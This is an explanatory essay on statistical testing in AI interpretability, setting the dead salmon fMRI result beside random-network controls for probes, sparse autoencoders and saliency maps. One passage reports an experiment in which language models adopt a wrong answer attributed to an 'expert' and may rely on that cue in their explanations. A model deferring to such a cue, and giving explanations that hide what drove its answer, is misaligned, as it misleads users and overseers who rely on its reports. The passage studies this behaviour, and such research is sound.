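# The Dead Salmon Problem in AI Interpretability: Null Models and Statistical Tests

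## The dead salmon and the claim about interpretability

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through many arithmetic steps. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that govern those steps. Because no programmer chooses the weights, reading the code does not reveal how the network reaches its answers. An interpretability method takes a network's inputs, internal values and outputs and returns an explanation of what the network does.

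Some of these methods return plausible explanations even for networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) calls such results dead salmons, after a brain-scanning study in which a common analysis found activity in a dead fish. A dead salmon is an explanation that a full analysis returns for a system that certainly lacks the mechanism described. To guard against these results, the paper recommends treating a claim about a network like any other statistical claim, by testing it against an explicit alternative and stating how uncertain it is.

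### The scan

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, a 2009 poster by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, describes putting a salmon in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. The salmon was mature, about 18 inches long, weighed 3.8 pounds, and "was not alive at the time of scanning". The researchers showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with twelve seconds of rest.

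Functional MRI divides the scanned volume into small blocks called voxels. For each of 8,064 voxels, Bennett and colleagues compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest and calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the photographs had no effect. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. Sixteen voxels passed, and several of them formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity. No voxel passed under either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, even when the team relaxed the corrected threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.25.

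Bennett, Baird and colleagues published the scan as a full paper under nearly the same title in 2010. The paper adds a second, smaller cluster in the spinal column. The two accounts differ on the number of photographs (15 in the poster, 48 in the paper) but give the same threshold and outcome.

### Multiple comparisons

A false positive is a result that passes the threshold although there is no real effect. At a threshold of 0.001, a single test of a non-existent effect has one chance in a thousand of producing one, which most researchers would accept. But a typical human brain scan contains about 130,000 voxels, and the usual analysis runs a test on each. Suppose that the tests are independent and that no voxel responds to anything. The expected number of false positives is then

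130,000 × 0.001 = 130,

and the probability of escaping without a single one is 0.999 to the power of 130,000, which is less than one in 10⁵⁶. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons: running many tests at once makes some false positives likely unless the researcher adjusts the threshold.

The same calculation for the salmon gives about eight false positives, half as many as Bennett and colleagues found. Two features of their analysis could explain the excess without any brain activity. They smoothed the images over a width of eight millimetres, as was routine, so the signals in neighbouring voxels rose and fell together and false positives tended to occur in clumps. They also did not adjust for the similarity between successive images, and omitting that adjustment can make p-values too small.

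Clumping is one reason a minimum cluster size, a popular safeguard at the time, offers little protection. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which a threshold of 0.005 with a ten-voxel minimum almost always produced significant clusters in pure noise. They also point out that researchers applied the same cut-offs to searches of 15,000 and 45,000 voxels, though searches of such different sizes need different cut-offs.

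The simplest proper correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To hold the probability of even one false positive to 5% over *m* tests, a researcher accepts only results with

*p* ≤ 0.05 / *m*.

This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which here is *m* × 0.05/*m* = 0.05. The tests don't have to be independent. For the salmon's 8,064 voxels, the corrected threshold is about 0.000006.

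Benjamini and Hochberg's correction has a milder aim. It limits the false discovery rate, the share of false positives to be expected among the results that a researcher declares significant. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, picks a tolerable share *q*, and finds the largest rank *k* at which

*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ (*k* / *m*) × *q*.

The *k* smallest p-values then count as significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependent ones. With *q* at 5%, the sixteenth-smallest of the salmon's 8,064 p-values would have to be below about 0.0001 to qualify at its rank, which is a tenth of the original threshold. Bennett and colleagues used this method and another that controls the probability of even one false positive while allowing for the smoothness of the image.

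None of this was new in 2009. The major software packages for brain imaging already included corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In 2008, 74% of the relevant brain-imaging articles in the journal *NeuroImage* used a correction (193 of 260), compared with 21% of posters at one conference session (9 of 42). Researchers were reluctant mainly because a stricter threshold removes real effects along with false ones, which reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect.

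Bennett and colleagues conceded much of this. They agreed that Bonferroni's correction is often too severe for brain images, since neighbouring voxels are not independent, and recommended the less severe alternatives. They also accepted a loose threshold if it is used only to choose a region that is then tested on separate data. They objected to publishing with no correction at all, because readers then cannot know what proportion of the reported results is false. This objection seems right, because researchers need to work out how many false positives to expect before they choose how many real effects to risk missing.

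### From voxels to activations

Researchers who study the inside of a neural network also have many places to look. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that a network computes internally for a given input. The standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes 768 of these numbers for every word or word fragment at each of its twelve layers.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property of the input from these activations, such as whether a sentence is favourable or hostile. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers often present latents as concepts that the model uses. A circuit is a part of a network said to be enough to produce a given behaviour. To check a circuit,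 researchers typically disable the rest of the network and see whether the behaviour remains.

The counterpart of the dead salmon is a random network, which has the same architecture as the network under study but random numbers in place of some or all of its trained weights. Méloux and colleagues collect reports of probes, SAEs and circuit searches producing plausible findings on random networks. They also cite a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a prediction, can still look sensible after the network's weights are scrambled.

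### Sentiment in an untrained BERT

Méloux, Dirupo and their co-authors François Portet and Maxime Peyrard released the first version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* on December 23, 2025 and a second on November 25, 2026. Between those dates, the paper was added to the 2026 website of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It most likely appeared in a workshop or another side event, because its page address has the same form as that of a workshop entry (ICML, 2026) and a different form from those of the main-conference papers in a list on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data.

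The paper opens with its own version of the dead salmon experiment. Méloux and colleagues took a BERT with random weights, which had never learned anything about films or English, and recorded its activations on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They then ran two ordinary analyses. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, produced some components that correlated with the sentiment of the reviews. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

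The first version of the paper described these results as highly significant. The second calls them only "nominally significant", meaning that the p-values are below the threshold before any correction, and the authors do not expect the correlations to survive one. The change is sensible, because anyone who tests 100 components at a threshold of 0.05 should expect about five to pass by luck. A few correlated components in a random network are therefore to be expected, like the false positives in the salmon study.

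A random network still gives different activations to different inputs, such as the words "awful" and "wonderful", so a probe trained on labelled examples can learn which activations go with which verdict. The information comes from the sentences, and only the probe has learned anything. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not address this, and a larger sample of reviews would only make the probe's advantage over chance more certain. The flaw is in using chance as the standard of comparison, which is why Méloux and colleagues propose using random networks instead.

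### Four ways to go wrong

The probe and the correlations thus fail for different reasons. Méloux and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure in all. Suppose a researcher claims that a trained model judges film reviews using one "sentiment direction" in its activations.

- The researcher may have picked the direction from too few reviews, or from too many candidates, so that a fresh sample would have pointed elsewhere. This is estimation error, and it covers the false positives of multiple comparisons.
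- Perhaps no single direction describes what the model does. A method that can only return single directions will return the best one available, however poor. The paper's measure of such a misfit is the residual risk, the error that remains for the best explanation of the permitted kind.
- Two quite different explanations may fit all the evidence equally well. The question is then not identifiable, because its possible evidence does not single out one explanation.
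- The measurement may not match the claim. A probe's accuracy shows that sentiment is recoverable from the activations, while the claim is that the model uses it. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can pick up properties that a network merely carries along from its input and never uses.

In the BERT demonstration, the correlations are probably estimation error, while the problem with the probe is a mismatch between measurement and claim. The probe does succeed, but its success doesn't show whether the network represents sentiment in any interesting sense.

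Méloux and colleagues therefore treat the salmon as the easy case. Its sixteen voxels were an estimation error with a known remedy, and they disappeared when Bennett and colleagues applied it. The other three failures would persist even with unlimited data and correct p-values. With more reviews, a researcher could estimate a badly fitting direction more precisely, but it would still fit badly. More reviews also wouldn't help the researcher choose between two explanations that agree on every measurement the researcher makes. The two controls also differ, since any apparent response to photographs in a dead brain must be noise, whereas a random network does process its input. Some of the patterns in the network's activations are real, which makes them harder to dismiss and easier to misread.

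Méloux and colleagues go further and attribute the failures they document to a common cause, the lack of identifiability. Their opening demonstration does little to support this, since it involves the first and last items on the list but not the third. The support has to come from other experiments, mainly those in which several incompatible circuits explain the same behaviour.

A sceptic could accept the whole list but argue that each failure belongs to a particular method, and that the cure is better methods rather than statistics. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far are themselves statistical remedies, introduced case by case: limits on the capacity of probes, cross-validation for SAEs, and random baselines. This is persuasive for those three, but less so for another improvement they list, amnesic probing, in which a researcher deletes a property from the activations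 and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Amnesic probing is a new experiment, and it helps because it measures something closer to the claim. Their proposed framework allows for such interventions but leaves researchers to work out which ones to use.

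## Testing a finding against random networks

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison with random networks into a five-step statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the trained network's result is no better than a random network's. Random networks are the main example of a null model, a control that keeps some properties of the system and destroys the one the claim is about.

1. State the claim, including the network, the inputs and the property. One testable claim is that a linear probe can read the sentiment of film reviews from layer 8 of BERT more accurately than from layer 8 of an untrained copy.
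2. Choose a score that rises as the explanation fits better. For a probe, this can be its accuracy on sentences kept out of its training. For a circuit, it can be how closely the circuit alone reproduces the network's behaviour.
3. Run the method on the trained network and record the score.
4. Create *B* random networks and run the whole method again on each. If the researcher tuned the probe or picked the best of several layers for the trained network, the random networks must get the same treatment. Otherwise the trained network has an advantage that has nothing to do with its training.
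5. Compute

*p* = (1 + number of random scores at least as high as the trained network's) / (*B* + 1).

Suppose a probe reaches 80% on the trained network, and three of 100 random networks do at least as well. Then *p* = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. The added ones count the trained network itself. If it were no different from the random networks, it would be equally likely to hold any of the 101 ranks, so its probability of finishing in the top five, which gives a *p* below 0.05, would be 5/101, or just under 5%. Without the added ones, a trained network that outperformed all 100 random ones would get a *p* of zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

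Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) used the formula in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* to find which parts of an input matter to a model's prediction. They replaced each part many times with plausible substitutes, computed *p* from the results and applied Benjamini and Hochberg's correction.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced an earlier control for probes, the control task, in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control. The subtraction is needed because accuracy alone depends on both what the activations encode and what the probe can learn, as *Excess Separability* (2026) explains. A flexible probe can memorise an arbitrary label for every common word, which lowers its selectivity. Random networks instead control for the information about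 the input that survives in a network without any training.

### Choosing the null model

Méloux and colleagues list several null models besides the fully random network. They answer different questions, so the choice should follow from the claim.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a higher score for the real network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Full reinitialisation: every weight is random | The architecture and the inputs | Training made the property easier to find |
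| Random blocks under trained embeddings | The architecture, the inputs and the learned vector for each word or word fragment | The trained layers do more than pass on what the embeddings contain |
| Partly trained checkpoint: a copy saved during training | Everything learned up to that point | Later training contributed |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The activations have some relation to the labels |
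| Random rotation of the activations | The lengths of the activation vectors and the angles between them | The finding depends on particular axes, such as single neurons |

Shuffling the labels is a popular test that takes little compute, but it is easy to pass. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes sorted cases into three classes using the activations of 13 language models. They were right 69% to 91% of the time with the real labels and 33.2% on average with shuffled labels, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The probe on the untrained BERT would very likely pass this test too.

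The same limit applies to the random vectors in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), which replace the activations and show how well a probe can do from the distribution of labels alone. Such controls are still useful for catching mistakes in the procedure. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) describes a careful version, with a shuffled-label probe at every layer that uses the same data split as the real probe. But a researcher who claims that a network learned something in training needs a control network without that training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) use such a control for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

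Rotation has the opposite problem when the method is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, *w* · *x*. After a rotation *R*, the weights *Rw* give the same sum, because *Rw* · *Rx* = *w* · *x*. Unless the training procedure favours particular axes, the probe therefore scores the same on every rotated copy. All *B* null scores equal the real one, and *p* is (1 + *B*)/(*B* + 1) = 1 however good the probe is. Rotation makes sense for a claim about a single neuron, because it mixes the neurons together.

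### Three probing experiments

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks. They used 20 random networks per task in the first version of their paper and 100 in the second.

The first task was classifying the sentiment of film reviews. For each layer of BERT, a linear probe was trained on activations averaged over each sentence, using 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation (the probe trains on nine tenths of the data and is scored on the remaining tenth, in rotation). Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing. Their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random networks at any layer, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. A plausible explanation is that the words of a review reveal much of its sentiment, and even random activations reflect those words.

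The results were more favourable for parts of speech, where the probes had to label individual words as nouns, verbs and so on in 500 sentences from a standard collection. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier research had found. BERT's advantage was large over a baseline that always names the most common label, but much smaller over random networks. Only the middle layers passed, so the test can confirm a finding as well as reject one.

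The third experiment revisited a result by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that a linear probe can read the location of a place from a language model's activations. Méloux and colleagues used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations for place names. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. As the null they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the blocks above them. R² was about 0.45 in the embeddings themselves and about 0.38 after random blocks. The trained model ended above this control. (The first version printed 0.12 for the embeddings, which contradicted its own statement that random blocks lowered the score to 0.38.)

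Much of the geographical information that the probe recovers is thus already in the embeddings. The embeddings are also trained, so this result does not show that the geographical knowledge is an artefact, but it weakens the idea that the model builds its map of the world mainly in its deeper layers. The control is also incomplete, because random blocks damage the information that passes through them. A trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the random blocks (0.38) and still do worse than the embeddings (0.45), so a claim that the trained blocks add geographical information needs both comparisons.

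A layer can fail the test and still contain the information. In the sentiment experiment, the probe beat guessing at every layer, so the information is clearly there. A failure means that the test found no evidence that training made the information easier to read. Training may have made no difference, or 1,000 sentences may be too few to reveal a small one. The layer may also hold the information in a form that a linear probe cannot use. *Excess Separability* makes this last point about negative probe results in general, and calls them weak evidence of absence.

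### Testing many layers

A researcher who tests a probe at every layer again faces the problem of multiple comparisons. The paper's text does not give the number of layers tested, so the following calculation, which is not from the paper, assumes 13 tests. The usual software returns 13 sets of activations for BERT, one for the embeddings and one for each of the twelve layers, according to the documentation quoted in the forum thread *Hidden states embedding tensors*.

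With 100 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, or 0.0099. Bonferroni's correction requires 0.05/13, or 0.0038. No layer could pass, even if it beat every random network by a huge margin. To make passing possible, the researcher needs

1/(*B* + 1) ≤ 0.05/13,

which means at least 259 random networks. If there were only twelve tests, 239 would do.

Benjamini and Hochberg's correction is easier to satisfy. It compares the third-smallest *p* with 3/13 × 0.05, or 0.0115, so the part-of-speech result could pass if at least three of the middle layers each beat all 100 random networks. Two would not be enough, because the limit for the second-smallest *p* is 0.0077. With the 20 random networks of the first version, the smallest possible *p* was 0.048, and all 13 layers would have had to reach it, so no finding confined to the middle layers could have passed.

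A better solution is to compare the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random network. Both then benefit equally from the search over layers, and the single test needs no correction. Nineteen random networks are enough to make a *p* of 0.05 possible. If random networks do much better at some layers than at others, the researcher should first put the scores on a common scale, for example by measuring each one in standard deviations from the random average at that layer. Otherwise nearly all the random networks' best scores may come from one layer and hide a real effect in another.

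In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026), an AI agent proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about how models trained on gene activity arrange genes in their activations. The null models shuffled the activations, the labels or the links between neighbouring genes. About 27 hypotheses passed the null model chosen for them. Fewer than 15 passed the strictest check, which required a finding to exceed the highest threshold set by any of the null models.

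One of the findings that failed shows how much the choice of null model matters. Loops in the arrangement of genes were significant in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue when compared with shuffled activations. When Kendiukhov instead rewired the links between neighbouring genes, keeping the number of links per gene, none of 24 tests was significant. Requiring a finding to pass the strictest null model still does not correct for the number of hypotheses tested. In 141 independent tests at the 5% level, about seven would be expected to pass by chance. Kendiukhov reduces that risk by requiring findings to hold across tissues and separate sets of genes.

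### Errors that remain

Testing against fully reinitialised networks removes results that nearly every random network produces, such as the probe's advantage over guessing, but it only limits how often other artifacts pass. Méloux and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that after full reinitialisation "no dead salmon artifacts can remain". A random network submitted as if it were the trained one is as likely as any other to finish in the top five of 101, so it passes at the 5% level about one time in twenty. If the researcher tests 13 layers separately and the layers are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. Real layers depend on each other, which usually makes the figure lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

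The test also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of texts. The random networks differ in their weights, but they all process the same texts, and a different sample of reviews might have given the trained network a smaller lead. A bootstrap can estimate this uncertainty. The researcher draws many new samples of the same size from the original texts, with replacement, so some texts appear more than once in a sample and others not at all. The researcher then repeats the analysis on each sample and reports the range that contains, say, 95% of the differences between the trained network and the random average. For parts of speech, the researcher should resample whole sentences, since words in the same sentence are related. Copies of one text must also stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the probe will be scored on examples it has already seen.

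### Objections

Interventions such as amnesic probing need null models too, even though sceptics can cite them when arguing for better methods rather than more statistics. An experiment in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows this. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models used the expert's supposed choice again when they explained their answers.

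In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that closely tracked the expert's choice (R² was 0.95). Editing the activations along it clearly changed the explanation, and did so more than editing along a random direction with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction in the same way, but with the labels for the expert's choice scrambled. This direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on information about the expert's choice. The comparison with a random direction had not revealed this. Eftekharizadeh concluded only that the models' use of the cue was "not established", since they might have used it by a route that the experiment did not test.

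Others hold that if an explanation helps people predict or fix a model, its performance against random networks hardly matters. Usefulness would be a demanding standard because, according to Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues in *Position*, explanations rarely influence real work. Méloux and colleagues share the practical aim but reply that a test of usefulness can also produce dead salmons if it has no null model and no estimate of uncertainty.

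The reply is right when the usefulness is supposed to come from understanding the network. Suppose a company uses a probe to filter hostile reviews. If it claims only that the filter works, a trial on new reviews is enough. If it also claims the filter works because the language model understands hostility, it should try the same probe on a random network. Equal performance on the two networks would undermine the second claim and suggest that the company could do without the trained model.

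The objection that these tests take too much computation is partly correct. Méloux and colleagues point out that nobody has to retrain the network under study, that several null models need at most one extra run per text, and that a bootstrap can reuse stored activations. They add that 20 random networks are enough to allow a *p* below 0.05. That is true of a single test, and when there are many tests, comparing each network's best layer keeps the number of random networks low. Their argument is weaker for methods that take a lot of computation themselves, such as training an SAE on a large model, because the test requires a new SAE for every random network.

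Burns and colleagues met the same difficulty and devised a cheaper test that replaces each part of the input only once. If a part is irrelevant, the replacement is as likely to raise the model's score as to lower it. The number of large rises therefore indicates how many of the large falls are due to luck. The researcher looks for the smallest cut-off *c* at which

(1 + number of rises of at least *c*) / (number of falls of at least *c*) ≤ 0.05,

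and accepts every part whose replacement lowers the score by at least *c*. The guarantee on the false discovery rate holds when the differences are independent. Since the numerator is never below one, at least 20 parts must qualify before any can. A similar test might suit a search through thousands of latents, but it could never find anything among 13 layers.

Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, from all these requirements. A researcher may look through activations freely and follow whatever seems interesting, but a result presented as a finding needs a test on data that played no part in the search. Bennett and colleagues allowed loose thresholds in brain imaging on the same condition. Eftekharizadeh followed this rule by dividing the questions into three sets, one for developing the methods, one for settling the remaining choices, and one for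 a final analysis run only once.

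## When a random control scores as well as the real thing

Méloux and colleagues say the harder dead salmons are effects that look large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. When the real and random networks score about the same, the result is hard to interpret because the method may have found nothing, a high score may be too easy to get, or the random network may contain real structure of its own. Two studies of SAEs show how to distinguish these explanations, one using random language models and the other using partly random SAEs. Researchers in image recognition had a similar dispute some years earlier.

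### The dispute over saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the network they are meant to explain. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, working from the output layer back toward the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they retrained the network on images with shuffled labels.

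Plain gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the prediction, changed a great deal when layers of the network were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while tracing the prediction back to the pixels, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a method this insensitive to what the network has learned cannot help anyone debug a model.

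For a third method, integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after much of the network was randomized, and the absolute pixel values still correlated with the original ones. When the comparison included the signs of the values, the correlation fell to about zero.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had determined the outcome. A handwritten digit on a blank background is the only thing to highlight, so even a random network can produce the right map. They built tasks in which the right map would look different. In one, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the one from a certain group of classes. With guided backpropagation, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random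 network's map covered both photographs.

Guided backpropagation therefore does depend on the model, although ordinary images may not reveal it. Yona and Greenfeld agreed that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but they considered the test weak because plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass it on the new tasks, which gives no reason to prefer either. A tie with a random network is thus evidence about the combination of method, task and measure, so a researcher needs to vary the task and the measure before blaming the method alone.

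### Randomising the model

Heap and colleagues presented their SAE study at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. They had first posted it in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each model:

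- the trained model
- a model with every weight random, in which each weight matrix kept its original mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model's actual starting weights, saved before training began
- a noise control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token (a word or word fragment) occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation

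Heap and colleagues judged the latents with an automated interpretability score. One language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then predicts from the description alone where the latent will be active. In this version of the test, the researchers marked certain tokens in each passage, and the predicting model judged whether the latent was active on them. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers scored 100 latents per SAE.

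For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping results, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models. The pattern was much the same for how well the SAE reconstructed the activations, with the random versions closer to the trained model than to the noise control.

This is weaker than a formal test. Heap and colleagues report results over multiple random seeds only for the smallest model, where they used five. Even if each seed gave a new random network, the smallest possible *p* by the formula used for probes would be 1/6. The evidence for a tie is instead the similar pattern across many layers and model sizes.

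One measure did separate the two kinds of network. For each latent, Heap and colleagues worked out the share *pᵢ* of its total activation that fell on each distinct token, and from these shares the entropy,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*.

The entropy is zero if a latent responds to a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens. It rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random models, meaning that most of their latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

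A latent from one random network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The describing model labeled it as representing people or entities with authority over something. Another latent was active on "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders", and like the first, it matched the spelling regardless of the meaning.

High entropy alone is not enough. The noise control's latents also had it, but they were active on scattered tokens that no description fitted. Only the trained models produced latents that responded to many different tokens and still had an accurate description, which is roughly what one would expect of a concept.

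There is a simple reason why a random network might yield describable latents. Suppose that an activation is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and the columns of *D* are the directions of those features. A random layer that multiplies by *W* produces

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

The same sparse list *z* remains, with new directions. An SAE that recovers it has found something real about the text, which the layer only passed on. Real layers also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can also make their input sparser, but they did not determine whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more.

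### Randomising the tool

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept the trained language model, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, and made parts of the SAE random. An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions to rebuild the activation:

*z* = *f*(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), *x̂* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*ₔ.

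The function *f* sets most entries of *z* to zero. The three baselines restrict one half and train the rest as usual.

- Frozen decoder: the directions stay at random values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- Frozen encoder: the patterns that activate each latent are random, apart from a learned threshold, and the decoder learns the directions.
- Partly frozen decoder: each direction starts at random and may move, as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stays at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

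Korznikov and colleagues compared the SAEs on four measures, including explained variance, sparse probing and causal editing. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates two classes, such as favourable and hostile reviews, and measures how accurately that latent alone classifies new examples. Causal editing swaps latents to change a fact, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan. Its score is the average of how well the edit works and how well other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris, are preserved.

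The fourth measure is automated interpretability. They drew 200 latents at random from each SAE and had GPT-4o-mini describe each one based on up to 15 of the passages that activated it most. Using that description, a second copy of GPT-4o-mini then predicted which of 100 test passages activated the latent. Half of them did. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, and random guessing would again give 0.5.

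The best baselines scored close to the trained SAE, with 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing and 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance. The results for one SAE design show that these baseline scores do not all come from the same baseline.

| Measure | Trained SAE | Partly frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
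|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE in every comparison. The partly frozen decoder comes closest overall, while the fully frozen versions reconstruct activations much less accurately. The fully frozen versions do somewhat better in a second SAE design, but still explain only about 58% and 60% of the variance.

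The partly frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Two random directions among Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, ignoring its sign. A limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to about 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a feature can end with a similarity of 0.6 to it, about thirty times the typical value. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any latent can line up exactly with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Their calculation leaves out partial alignment, which every latent can achieve and which may be enough to score well on these measures.

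When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, causal editing fell only to 0.68 and sparse probing to 0.64. They take this as further evidence that the measures are easy to satisfy. The result also fits the other reading, that even a small amount of learning makes a large difference, because the fully frozen decoder scored only 0.55 on editing.

The word "match" in the paper's abstract is too strong. In tests across three seeds, trained SAEs did significantly better than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Tests with only three seeds can easily miss real differences, so the remaining comparisons don't show that trained and frozen SAEs perform equally well.

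### The best of 73,728 latents

For each concept, sparse probing searches the Gemma SAEs' 73,728 latents and uses only the best one. This creates a multiple comparisons problem close in scale to that of a brain scan. At a threshold of 0.001, about 74 latents would pass by chance even if none were related to the concept.

Sparse probing already guards against that sort of luck, because the chosen latent has to classify examples that weren't used to choose it. But the search creates another problem, which new data doesn't solve. Suppose that a concept corresponds to one direction in the activations. A typical random direction has a similarity of 0.02 to it, but the largest of 73,728 draws from a bell curve lies about 4.3 standard deviations above the average, so the best of the random directions will have a similarity of about 0.09. That latent carries some information about the concept, even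 on new text, but it does so without any training, because the dictionary is large enough to include such a direction by chance.

The remedy is to run the same search through a control dictionary of the same size. The trained SAE scores 0.72, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. A frozen encoder, whose latents respond to random patterns, scores 0.64, so well over half of the trained SAE's gain over guessing comes from having so many latents to choose from.

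The frozen encoder is the more informative control here because sparse probing and automated interpretability scores use only the encoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE so that every latent had the wrong direction, and both scores hardly changed. Freezing the decoder does not restrict the encoder, so a good result on these scores is less surprising than it sounds. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents that Korznikov and colleagues examined had an interpretability score above 0.7.

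Chanin also built an SAE whose weights were all random, adjusted to have as many latents active at a time as the trained SAE. It scored 0.69 for interpretability, compared with 0.79 for the trained SAE, and 0.29 for causal editing, compared with 0.70. These measures therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a fully random one.

### What a tie can mean

The first abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* came close to the most pessimistic conclusion, that SAEs find nothing, when it said that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The best support for this claim is a synthetic test. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the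 SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common.

The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues discount this result because frozen versions of TopK also did well on real activations. That argument is weak on their own terms, because if the usual measures cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features, a tie on those measures cannot show that TopK has missed them. Recovery also depends on how difficult the test is. Heap and colleagues found that a simple SAE could recover nearly all of 512 features in 256 dimensions at the right setting.

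A second possibility is that the structure is real but belongs to the data. The results of Heap and colleagues support this, since destroying the consistency of the tokens damaged the score far more than randomising the model's weights did. If so, a latent for "Stark" is a correct finding about English text, and is mistaken only if someone presents it as a concept the network learned. The data's contribution will vary with the material, as with saliency maps. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen and others in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. Heap's team suggests that useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in language, need not be rare in the data, so an SAE is less likely to pick them up from the input alone.

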